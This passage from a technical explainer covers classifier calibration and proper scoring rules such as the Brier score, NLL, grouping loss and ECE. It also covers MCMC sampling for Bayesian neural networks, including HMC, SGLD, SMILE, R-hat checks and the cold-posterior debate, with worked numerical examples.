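| NLL, calibration error | 0.022 | 0.144 | 0 |
| NLL, refinement | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| **NLL, total** | 0.523 | 0.470 | 0.693 |

A is better calibrated than B, but B has better Brier and NLL scores because it separates the classes better. The classifier that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the classes apart. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, therefore describe both scores as measures of overall quality rather than of calibration alone.

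NLL comes much closer than the Brier score to ranking A above B. B's better refinement gives it a lead of 0.175 in NLL, but its worse calibration cancels 0.122 of that. In the Brier score, B's worse calibration cancels only 0.003 of a 0.070 lead. If B predicted 0.999 and 0.001 for the same two groups, its Brier score would hardly change, at 0.100, but its NLL would rise to 0.692, worse than A's.

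B would still be the more informative classifier. Flipping one in eight of B's answers at random would produce groups containing 80% and 20% foxes, exactly like A's, but no random flipping could turn A's groups into B's. Bröcker calls a forecast "sufficient" for another when it can be used to reproduce the other in this way, and proves that the sufficient forecast always has at least as much resolution. He also points out that sufficiency doesn't determine which forecast has the better score unless both are calibrated. Bayesian averaging can therefore improve NLL by a large amount without recognizing images any better. Changing B's forecasts from 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.99 and 0.01 improves its NLL by 0.22 without changing how it sorts any photograph.

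### Different images behind the same probability

Calibration compares predictions with the average frequency in a group, but the images in a group may differ. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns some patients a 60% risk of cancer. Sixty per cent of them do have cancer, but 60% would be the wrong risk for every patient if everyone in one half of the group had cancer and only 20% of the other half did.

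Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, include this effect in the split. With $q$ for the true class probabilities of an individual image, refinement divides into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[e(c)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(c,q)]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Their worked example has eight cases. A model gives four of them a 0.9 probability of being positive, and three are, so the calibrated value is 0.75. Given the features, however, two of the four were certain to be positive and the other two had even odds, so 0.75 is too low for the first pair and too high for the second. The remaining four cases all have even odds, and the model gives them 0.3. Its Brier score, summed over both classes, is 0.5, of which 0.0625 is calibration loss, 0.0625 is grouping loss and 0.375 is loss that no model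 could avoid. The corresponding parts of the NLL are 0.090, 0.108 and 0.520. Raising the prediction of 0.3 to 0.4 nearly halves the calibration loss in the Brier score and does not change the grouping loss.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, interpret grouping loss as the information lost when a classifier reduces an image to a few probabilities. In their example, the prediction is always 0.5, but the true probability is 0.9 for half the cases and 0.1 for the other half. Under the one-component Brier score, the calibration error is zero, the grouping loss is 0.16, and the irreducible loss is 0.09. For NLL, they equate grouping loss with the information the image holds about the label beyond what the prediction provides.

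Recalibration only changes the probabilities assigned to each group of images, so it can reduce the calibration error but not the grouping loss. To reduce the grouping loss, the classifier must distinguish images that it now treats alike. The irreducible part is fixed for given pixels and can fall only with richer inputs, such as sharper photographs. Averaging over weight samples combines several predictions for each image, so it can change both the grouping and the calibration. It does not necessarily improve calibration. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also show that an average of perfectly calibrated classifiers is generally not calibrated.

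Reducing one loss can increase another. Shaker and Hüllermeier illustrate this with decision trees, which sort cases into leaves and predict the class frequencies of the training cases in each leaf. A tree with one leaf has no calibration error, a grouping loss of 0.15 and an expected Brier score of 0.50. One split cuts the grouping loss to 0.025 and adds only 0.005 of calibration error, so the score improves to 0.38. Splitting until every leaf contains training cases of a single class raises the calibration error to 0.29 and the score to about 0.75, because each prediction then relies on very few cases.

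Researchers can't compute grouping loss directly without $q$, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on it. They group images with similar confidence, then use a decision tree to split each group into regions according to the network's internal features. If predictions with confidence 0.7 are right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, an overall accuracy of 70% hides the difference. They fit the tree on half of the images and measure accuracy on the other half, since a tree can find spurious regions in the data used to build it.

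Fifteen networks trained on ImageNet showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, although the estimate is a lower bound, so a value near zero can't rule it out. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes, most of the networks had a substantial amount. The confidence of a ConvNeXt network recalibrated on such images matched the observed frequencies overall, but the network was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another.

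### Measuring calibration error and refinement

Murphy's formula needs many images with exactly the same prediction. A neural network almost never repeats a predictive distribution, so the frequencies $c$ are unavailable. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove a result that avoids the problem. Refinement equals the lowest expected score that any function of the classifier's predictions can reach, and the calibration error is the distance from the original score to that minimum. The best function is the one that replaces every $p$ with its $c$. This suggests a procedure:

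1. Score the original predictions on the test images.
2. Fit a recalibration function on separate labelled images that played no part in training. For neural networks a common choice is temperature scaling.
3. Apply the function to the test predictions and score them again.
4. Take the new score as the refinement and the drop as the calibration error.

With perfect recalibration, classifier A's NLL would fall from 0.523 to 0.500 and B's from 0.470 to 0.325. In practice, the estimate depends on the function in step 2. A function that is too simple can't correct every error, and the uncorrected part then counts as refinement. A very flexible function can fit noise in a small dataset.

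In Siegert's weather example, the estimated calibration error of the same forecasts depended on the recalibration method. Forecasts of whether each of 27 European summers would be warmer than the previous one had a one-component Brier score of 0.139. Recalibration lowered it to 0.116 with five bins and to 0.128 with a smooth logistic curve, so the estimated calibration error was 0.022 with the bins and 0.010 with the curve. Siegert fitted and scored both corrections on the same 27 summers, which makes the more flexible one look better than it should. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that a split computed on a single sample overestimates how much recalibration could improve the score, which is why step 2 uses separate images. With separate data, the drop in score can be negative, in which case Siegert advises keeping the original forecasts and setting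 the calibration error to zero.

For two classes, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) recalibrates with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases as the predicted probability rises. The method doesn't require choosing bins, and its terms add up exactly to the original score. Siegert found that the terms in binned versions of Murphy's formula add up to a slightly different total, because these versions replace all predictions in a bin with their mean.

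### Choosing when to stop training

Berta and colleagues used the procedure to decide when to stop training a network. Researchers often save a copy of the network after each epoch (one pass through the training images) and keep the one with the lowest NLL on a validation set held back from training. When Berta and colleagues split the validation NLL of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they found that calibration error and refinement reached their lowest values at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total is a compromise that minimizes neither. Late in training, the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described worsens calibration, while the network's ability to tell the classes apart can still improve.

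One recommended method chooses the training epoch by refinement alone, because calibration, unlike refinement, is easy to repair afterwards. After every epoch, the method fits a softmax temperature to the validation predictions and records the remaining NLL. When training ends, it keeps the network with the lowest value and applies temperature scaling to it.

They tested this with two network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), training each network ten times on each dataset for 300 epochs. Adding temperature scaling to a network chosen in the ordinary way improved its test NLL considerably. Choosing the epoch by refinement improved it further, and more consistently than choosing by validation accuracy. On tabular data, the method helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results for smaller datasets were noisy.

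The NLL that remains after temperature scaling measures refinement exactly only if the scaling can remove all the calibration error. Berta and colleagues prove that it can for a linear classifier and two equally common classes whose features follow normal distributions of the same shape, centred at opposite points. Real images don't meet that condition, so the estimate is biased, though fitting only the temperature leaves little room for overfitting. They also found that the Brier score reacts less than NLL to sudden changes in calibration, and suggest it for people who don't want to fit a temperature after every epoch. The stopping rule affects comparisons with Bayesian averaging because it helps to determine how good the single network is.

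### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Most papers on image classifiers measure calibration without a proper score. They sort the test images into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and compute the average confidence and the accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

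$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where bin $b$ contains $n_b$ images. The calibration gaps that Guo and colleagues reported for the ResNet and LeNet are ECE values.

ECE is easy to read, but it doesn't measure how informative a classifier's predictions are. In the fox example, A has an ECE of 0.05, B has 0.09 and the classifier that always answers 0.5 has zero. Accuracy, Brier score and NLL rank the three in the opposite order. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) makes the same point for any number of classes. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image a probability of 0.1 for each class is calibrated in the strictest sense but no more accurate than random guessing. A method can therefore lower its ECE by becoming less informative, so an ECE is of little use without an accuracy or a proper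 score next to it.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model classifies half of the images in a bin with confidence 0.81 and 91% accuracy, and the other half with confidence 0.89 and 79% accuracy. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it contributes nothing to the ECE. If the bin were split at 0.85, each half would have a gap of 0.10. Wide bins therefore bias the estimate downwards by letting opposite errors cancel.

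Narrow bins cause the opposite bias, because chance differences between accuracy and confidence count as positive whichever direction they go. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has a bin of 25 images with confidence 0.8, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.06 on average, and this difference counts as miscalibration in the ECE. With 2,500 images, the difference shrinks to about 0.006. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an experiment by Gruber and Buettner in which, on small samples, a perfectly calibrated model could have a higher estimated error than a mediocre one. Comparing ECE values from different papers is therefore unsafe unless the numbers of bins and images match.

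The usual ECE also has the weakness of measuring calibration only for the class with the highest probability. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox on a set of images where the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The ECE is zero, although the classifier swaps the probabilities of dog and fox. The calibration part of the Brier score, summed over classes, is 0.08, and that of NLL is 0.22. Some researchers, including Shaker and Hüllermeier, instead compute an ECE for each class and average the results. That version needs many images of every class, and ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues considered too few.

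### Estimating the calibration part of a proper score

The divergence $\mathbb{E}[d(p,c)]$ compares whole distributions, so it isn't restricted to the top class. Gruber calls it a proper calibration error when it comes from a proper score, and in his 2025 thesis he develops ways to estimate it without first fitting a recalibration function. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) presents one of these. The average score on the test images is a good estimate of the total, so the method estimates refinement and subtracts it. The difficult step is estimating the class frequencies among images with nearly the same predictive distribution. The method works for any proper score of this kind, and switching from the Brier score to NLL only requires a different entropy function. Its bias disappears as the number of test images grows, but the estimate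 may still be biased on a small test set.

These estimators have settings, much as ECE has bins, and different settings give different answers. Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, offer a way to choose among them for the squared calibration error in the Brier score. They turn the estimation into a regression problem over pairs of images, so researchers can measure each estimator's prediction error on held-out pairs and use it to tune and compare estimators. Gruber and Bach recommend separate training, validation and test images for estimating calibration, which is more data than most classifier evaluations set aside for it.

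Moskvichev and Sejdinovic suspect that every sufficiently complex model would fail a strict test of calibration, and ask only which of several models is best calibrated. ECE is poorly suited to this comparison because it also depends on how often a model makes each prediction. Their measure compares each predicted distribution with the distribution of labels among the cases that receive that prediction, and combines information from nearby predictions using a similarity function instead of bins. In their experiments, it ranked models more consistently than earlier measures did. But it isn't a component of NLL or the Brier score, so it can't be used to determine how much of the difference between two classifiers' scores comes from calibration.

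## Drawing weight samples from the posterior

A score computed on a Bayesian average measures the quality of Bayesian averaging only if the weight samples come from the posterior or something close to it. Researchers cannot draw such samples directly for a deep network, so they use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC starts from some set of weights and repeatedly makes a partly random move, following rules that make the resulting chain spend time in each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. This guarantee holds only in the long run, and methods that use less computation provide only part of it.

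### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats a set of weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which low ground means high posterior density. It needs only the log density up to a constant, $f(w)=\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)+\log p(w)$, and its gradient. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a random momentum $m$, with one standard normal number for each weight.
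2. Take a leapfrog step, which uses the gradient to change the momentum and the momentum to move the weights.
3. Repeat the leapfrog step many times. The end point $w'$, with momentum $m'$, is the proposal.
4. Accept the proposal with the probability given below. Otherwise keep the old weights and count them again as a sample.

A leapfrog step of size $\Delta$ changes the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half:

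$$m\leftarrow m+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\Delta\, m,\qquad m\leftarrow m+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w)$$

The acceptance probability is

$$\min\left\{1,\;\exp\left(f(w')-f(w)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert m'\rVert^2\right)\right\}$$

The exponent is the drop in the particle's total energy, $-f(w)+\frac12\lVert m\rVert^2$. A particle without friction keeps its energy, so in a perfect simulation the exponent would be zero and HMC would accept every proposal. The actual simulation takes finite steps, which change the energy a little. HMC always accepts a proposal with lower energy, but it accepts one whose energy is 0.1 higher about 90% of the time and one whose energy is 3 higher about 5% of the time. These rejections correct for the error of the finite steps, so the chain's long-run distribution is exactly the posterior.

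HMC needs a very small step size for a deep network. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet. The average acceptance probability fell from 72% with a step size of 0.00001 to 22% with 0.0001 and 12.5% with 0.0005.

### The length of a trajectory

A short trajectory ends close to where it began, so successive samples are nearly the same. Izmailov and colleagues recommend a total length of

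$$\tau=\frac{\pi\alpha}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. The reason is easiest to see for a single weight whose distribution is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$. The gradient of its log density is $-w/\alpha^2$, which pulls the weight back towards zero like a spring. Starting from $w_0$ with momentum $m_0$, the weight at time $t$ is

$$w(t)=w_0\cos\frac{t}{\alpha}+\alpha\, m_0\sin\frac{t}{\alpha}$$

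At $t=\pi\alpha/2$ the cosine is zero and the sine is one, so the weight is $\alpha m_0$. Since $m_0$ is a fresh standard normal number, this weight is an exact draw from the target distribution, independent of $w_0$. A trajectory twice as long would end at $-w_0$ and add no randomness.

For CIFAR-10 they used a prior variance of 1/5, so $\alpha$ is 0.447 and $\tau$ is 0.702. Dividing $\tau$ by the step size of 0.00001 gives 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample. Each step needs a new gradient over the whole training set, which they cut to 40,960 images so that it would divide evenly among 512 of Google's TPU chips. One sample took roughly an hour. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each as burn-in (the period before a chain settles) and kept the next 240. The sampling took over 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for the SGD network they used as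 a comparison. They present HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation and don't recommend it for everyday use.

The trajectory rule is exact for the prior, but the sampler has to explore the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights had nearly the same standard deviation in their posterior samples as in the prior. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) explain why in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. In a network with more neurons than the task needs, many changes to the weights leave the predictions unchanged. The likelihood is flat in those directions, so the prior alone determines how far the weights spread. The resemblance holds for individual weights, but Kobialka and colleagues also found an intricate pattern of correlations between weights in their samples that the prior doesn't have.

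### Cheaper samplers and the biases they accept

Stochastic-gradient MCMC (SGMCMC) estimates the gradient from a small batch of images, as SGD does. The simplest version is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). With $N$ training images, a batch $B$ of $n$ images and a step size $h$, the gradient estimate is

$$\hat g(w)=\nabla\log p(w)+\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$$

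and the update, as Tan and Jiao (2026) give it in *HyperMC*, is

$$w_{k+1}=w_k+\frac{h}{2}\,\hat g(w_k)+\sqrt{h}\,\xi_k$$

where $\xi_k$ is a vector of standard normal numbers. Without the last term this is ordinary SGD with weight decay. The added noise keeps the weights from settling at a peak.

SGLD has no accept-or-reject step, because computing the acceptance probability would require the full training set again. Its samples are therefore biased in two ways, and for a single weight we can work out both. Suppose the posterior is normal with variance $\alpha^2$ and the error of the batch gradient has variance $v$. In the long run, the SGLD samples have variance

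$$\alpha^2\;\frac{1+hv/4}{1-h/(4\alpha^2)}$$

The numerator contains the effect of batch noise, and the denominator contains the effect of uncorrected finite steps. Both effects make the samples too spread out. If $hv/4$ and $h/(4\alpha^2)$ are both 0.1, the variance is 22% too high. Izmailov and colleagues expect the same direction of error in deep networks. A smaller step size reduces both biases but makes the chain explore more slowly.

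Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) adds momentum, so the chain keeps moving in a consistent direction for many steps:

$$m\leftarrow(1-h\gamma)\,m+h\,\hat g(w)+\sqrt{2h\gamma}\,\xi,\qquad w\leftarrow w+h\,m$$

The friction $\gamma$ removes energy and the injected noise adds it back, and the two balance when the weights follow the posterior. Batch noise adds further energy that the friction doesn't account for, so SGHMC has the same two biases as SGLD. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) show in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that without the injected noise, the update becomes ordinary SGD with momentum.

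In a cyclical schedule, each cycle begins with large steps, which move the chain quickly to new regions but are less accurate, and ends with small steps, which follow the posterior more closely. The program saves weights only at the end of a cycle. Wenzel and colleagues used cycles of 50 epochs in a run of 1,500, started sampling after epoch 150 and obtained 27 weight samples. In exchange for the faster movement, the samples can be biased, because the inaccurate early part of a cycle determines where the accurate part begins, and there may be too few small steps to undo that. SGLD with this schedule is called cyclical SGLD.

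Samplers without an acceptance rate are also harder to tune, because there is no direct sign that the steps are too large. Tan and Jiao compare settings by their kernel Stein discrepancy, which tests whether the samples are consistent with the gradients of the log posterior. They run many settings briefly, drop the worst and run the rest for longer. A low discrepancy doesn't prove that the samples cover the whole posterior, because the gradients around one isolated peak are nearly the same however much probability the other peaks hold.

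### Starting chains from trained networks

A chain that starts from random weights may take a long time to reach weights that fit the data. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that many chains for small regression networks got stuck almost immediately, especially when the networks used ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, the gradient gives the sampler no information about how to change that unit's weights.

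Their remedy is to train several networks normally, start one chain from each, and pool the samples. If each chain contributed only its starting point, the result would be a deep ensemble. They measured the benefit with the log pointwise predictive density (LPPD), the average log of the density that the pooled prediction gives to the true outcome. Higher is better, and for a classifier LPPD is minus the NLL of the Bayesian average. With 1,000 samples, LPPD was higher than the deep ensemble's on all six regression datasets, and ten samples were enough on five of them. Chains that started from trained networks needed 100 warm-up steps, while the best of the other chains needed 10,000.

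A warm-started chain still needs a burn-in period, because it has to move away from the peak where SGD ended before its samples are representative. After that, warm-started chains represent the area around each trained network better than a deep ensemble does. But if they can't move between areas, the number of samples from each area depends on where training ended, which is also a weakness of deep ensembles.

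### How SMILE works

Even with good starting points, the accept-or-reject step requires a lot of computation in large networks. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, explain that the error in the energy grows with the number of weights, so the step size must shrink to keep the acceptance rate from collapsing. They argue that it makes little sense to use so much computation to eliminate the error from finite steps while the errors from starting in the wrong place and from having only finitely many samples are larger. Their sampler omits the accept-or-reject step and keeps the step size small enough to control the error from finite steps.

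Their particle also moves differently from the one in HMC. It travels at constant speed, and the gradient can only turn it. The method still used the full training set for every gradient. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted it to small batches and called the result SMILE, for stochastic microcanonical Langevin ensembles. If $u$ is the direction of travel, a vector of length one, and $d$ is the number of weights, SMILE follows

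$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^{\top})\,\frac{\hat g(w)}{d-1}\,dt$$

The factor $I-uu^{\top}$ removes the part of the gradient that points along $u$, so the speed never changes. Unlike SGLD, SMILE adds no artificial noise, because the batch gradient is already noisy.

This works only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. The random turns then leave the long-run distribution unchanged, however strong they are. Batch noise in a real network is much stronger for some weights than for others. Sommer, Diao and colleagues prove that such uneven noise makes the particle drift, so any long-run distribution differs from the posterior. They tested this on a ten-dimensional normal distribution with very unequal spreads. The bias, measured as the squared error in the average of the squared coordinates relative to their variance, was 0.003 with even noise and 0.245 with uneven noise.

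Preconditioning reduces this bias by rescaling the weights. The sampler keeps a running estimate of how noisy each weight's gradient is and divides that gradient by the estimate, so that every rescaled weight receives noise of about the same size. In the same test, preconditioning cut the bias from 0.245 to 0.038. A full correction would also account for correlations between the noise in different weights and for the way the noise changes as the particle moves. Both corrections take too much computation for a large network, so some bias remains.

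Preconditioning didn't make the sampler stable. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet of 428,000 weights, SMILE ran off into regions of very low likelihood at every step size tried, with and without preconditioning. With steps that are too large, numerical errors build up and the chain has no accept-or-reject step to stop them. Sommer, Diao and colleagues therefore added a guard based on energy, which the ideal motion would conserve:

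1. After each step, measure how much the energy has changed.
2. Compare the change with the recent distribution of such changes, modelled as a Gamma distribution (a skewed distribution over positive numbers).
3. If the change is above the 98th percentile, return to the previous weights and set the momentum to zero.
4. Otherwise keep the new weights.

The sampler also shrinks the step size by 2% after unusually large changes and increases it by 2% after unusually small ones. With these additions, SMILE ran on a ResNet with 11.2 million weights. The guard resembles HMC's accept-or-reject step, but its purpose is to prevent severe failures, and its fixed cut-off doesn't correct the long-run distribution.

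### Checking convergence with R-hat

The usual check on a sampler is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they reach the same distribution. The statistic R-hat compares the spread of all samples with the spread within each chain. Take some quantity, such as one weight or the probability of "fox" for one photograph, and let $M$ chains produce $N$ samples each. If $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $V$ the variance of the chain means, then the version that Izmailov and colleagues used is

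$$\hat R=\frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{W}-\frac{N-1}{MN},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{N-1}{N}\,W+V$$

Suppose three chains of 240 samples each give "fox" a probability that varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the chain means are 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, R-hat is 1.05. If the means are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, it is 2.33, because each chain has explored a different part of the range. (Many programs take a square root, which would turn 1.1 into about 1.05.)

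For the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, about 91% of the R-hat values were below 1.1. On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, 98% were. R-hat was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space. Izmailov and colleagues also compared the average predictions of one chain with those of the other two. The two averages gave the same class for 94% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

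Chains can disagree on the weights but agree on the predictions because a network has many equivalent arrangements of its weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output. The neurons in a layer of 16 can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Two chains that settle in different orderings can describe exactly the same functions and still have a very large R-hat for the weights. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues therefore consider the usual R-hat unsuitable for the weights of a network. They cut each chain into four pieces, compare the pieces with one another, and check whether the chain's LPPD levels off as samples accumulate. Both checks can detect a chain that is still drifting, but not a region that no chain has visited.

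### Whether the HMC chains covered the posterior

A serious objection to relying on agreement between predictions is that the chains can agree and still sample the posterior in the wrong proportions. The posterior is a distribution over weights, and some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. A simple way of telling cats from dogs may occupy a huge region of weight space, while a complicated one that fits the training images equally well may occupy a tiny region. A correct average gives the simple function more influence because its region is larger. The chains may spend too much time in small regions, which would give too much influence to functions that probably work worse on new images. If every chain had this same error, the predictions would match and their R-hat would be close to 1. The large R-hat values for some weights would then be a sign that the sampler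 had failed.

Those values are weaker evidence than they seem, because symmetry between neurons alone can produce them. A chain that stays in one ordering of the neurons misses nothing if the other orderings are exact copies. Moving quickly between regions is also fine, because HMC's accept-or-reject step keeps the posterior as the long-run distribution, so a chain that moves freely will eventually sample each region in the right proportion. The main risk is a chain that rarely moves between regions that aren't copies of each other, and 290 iterations may be too few to correct a bad start.

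Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that most of the posterior probability could lie in a region their sampler never found, and the diagnostics don't rule this out. The chains' predictions also don't agree perfectly, since about 9% of the R-hat values on CIFAR-10 were above 1.1. Kobialka and colleagues' results on smaller networks are mildly reassuring, because the log pointwise predictive density stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains, but it would also level off if every chain missed the same region.

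Poor predictions wouldn't prove that the sampling had failed, because exact Bayesian averaging is guaranteed to predict best on average only when the data come from the assumed prior and likelihood. Researchers choose the normal prior over weights mostly for convenience. The HMC average was more accurate than the SGD network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and fell behind it only on heavily corrupted ones. The HMC samples are the best available reference for the posterior of a network this size, but nobody has shown that they cover it.

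### Choices that change the posterior

Even a perfect sampler draws from whatever posterior the researcher has specified, and some common training techniques, such as batch normalization, make it unclear what that posterior is. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch, so the prediction for one training image depends on the other images in the batch. The likelihood therefore no longer factors into one term per image. Izmailov and colleagues replaced batch normalization with filter response normalization, which treats each image separately. They also replaced ReLU with a smoother function, which raised HMC's acceptance rate.

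They varied the prior variance on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, with 40 samples per setting, and found that it had less effect than one might expect. Very small variances hurt performance because they force the weights towards zero, but a wide range of larger values worked about equally well, and every setting beat SGD. They suggest that a wide prior makes nearly every sampled network very confident, so widening it further changes little. Averaging can correct this overconfidence where the networks disagree, and successive HMC samples did disagree on some CIFAR-10 test images, switching between probabilities near one and near zero for the true class. The shape of the prior also mattered little on IMDB, where accuracy ranged from 86.3% to 86.9% across three families of priors.

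Data augmentation is harder to fit into Bayes' rule. It trains the network on many versions of each image, made by random flips and shifts. Counting every version as a separate observation in the likelihood treats 50,000 labelled photographs as millions. If the log-likelihood is instead averaged over the versions of each photograph, the result doesn't correspond to a proper probability for the labels. Izmailov and colleagues avoided the problem by using no augmentation in their HMC runs. Wenzel and colleagues, who used it, reached very different conclusions about the posterior.

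### The cold-posterior dispute

Wenzel and colleagues changed the sharpness of the posterior with a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal{D})\propto\bigl(p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

$T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and a value below 1 gives a "cold" one. Setting $T$ to 0.1 has the same effect as copying every training image ten times and dividing the variance of a normal prior by ten. As $T$ approaches zero, the posterior concentrates at its highest peak. $T$ is different from the softmax temperature used in temperature scaling.

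In their experiments with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average at $T=1$ had worse accuracy and NLL than a single network trained with SGD. Both improved greatly below $T=0.1$, and the average was still better than the SGD network at $T=0.0001$. Cooling also improved the Brier score. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier papers had often used cold posteriors too, in one case because of a programming mistake, and Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a Bayesian deep network performed well at $T=1$. This challenged the whole approach, since sampling more accurately does not help if the true posterior predicts badly.

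The first explanation tested was error in the sampler, a version of SGHMC with cyclical steps and preconditioning. If sampling error made temperatures below 1 predict best, it should do so even where $T=1$ is known to be best. On data generated from the prior and model of a small network, where this is known, both HMC and the sampler predicted best at $T=1$. On CIFAR-10, the best temperature stayed below 1 when the batch size changed from 32 to 256. These checks count against sampling error, though the comparison with HMC covered only networks with ten units per layer.

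### Augmentation as the cause

If augmentation causes the effect, the effect should disappear without it. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with Wenzel and colleagues' code, on the same type of network. They also tried both batch normalization and filter response normalization, in case batch normalization was the cause.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
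|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling improved results when the data were augmented and worsened them otherwise, regardless of normalization. A plausible reason is that augmentation gives the network more information than the likelihood accounts for, so the posterior at $T=1$ is too wide and cooling restores some of the missing weight. Sampling error can't be the whole explanation for CIFAR-10, because the sampler was the same in every row.

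Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it there. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the reviews at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and NLL. They also ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with its default settings and got an NLL of 0.35 at $T=1$, much better than the 0.45 reported in the original paper. The effect on text may therefore have come from the sampler's settings.

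Cooling the posterior is still useful in practice on CIFAR-10. A cold posterior with augmentation gives the lowest NLL in the table, 0.282, and no run at $T=1$ came close. Getting the benefit of augmentation requires either a low temperature or a better way to include augmented images in the likelihood.

### Clean labels, priors and underfitting

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the cold posterior effect arises because common priors lead to models that assume much more label noise than the data contain. The labels in CIFAR-10, for example, are of high quality, so having someone label the same images again would add little information. Cooling the posterior reduces the label noise that the model assumes.

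Careful curation could have a similar effect. Suppose a photograph enters a dataset as "cat" only after three people have independently called it a cat. If each person gives that label with probability $p$, the probability that all three do is $p^3$. A likelihood that uses $p$ counts only one of the three labels. Raising the likelihood to the power of 3, as a temperature of 1/3 does, corrects this.

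Under both versions, cooling should help on clean labels and help less on noisy ones. The runs without augmentation suggest that clean labels alone are not enough for cooling to help. CIFAR-10's labels were just as clean in those runs, but cooling to 0.1 made the predictions worse. Milder cooling might still have helped, since the test compared only two temperatures.

Wenzel and colleagues attributed more of the problem to the prior. They drew random weights for their ResNet from a standard normal distribution and examined its predictions on CIFAR-10 images. A typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes for almost every image, which doesn't match what people reasonably believe about photographs before training. If the prior is the cause, a better one should make $T=1$ the best temperature. They tried normal priors with several variances, and the best temperature stayed well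 below 1 for all of them.

A bad prior should also do the most harm when there are few training examples to outweigh it, but their results were mixed. As they reduced the training set, the posterior at $T=1$ held up better than SGD on CIFAR-10 but worse on film reviews. The good HMC results at $T=1$ came from a plain normal prior, so such a prior isn't enough to cause the effect. The question stayed open, and *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) considers whether a prior that favours confident predictions could replace a low temperature.

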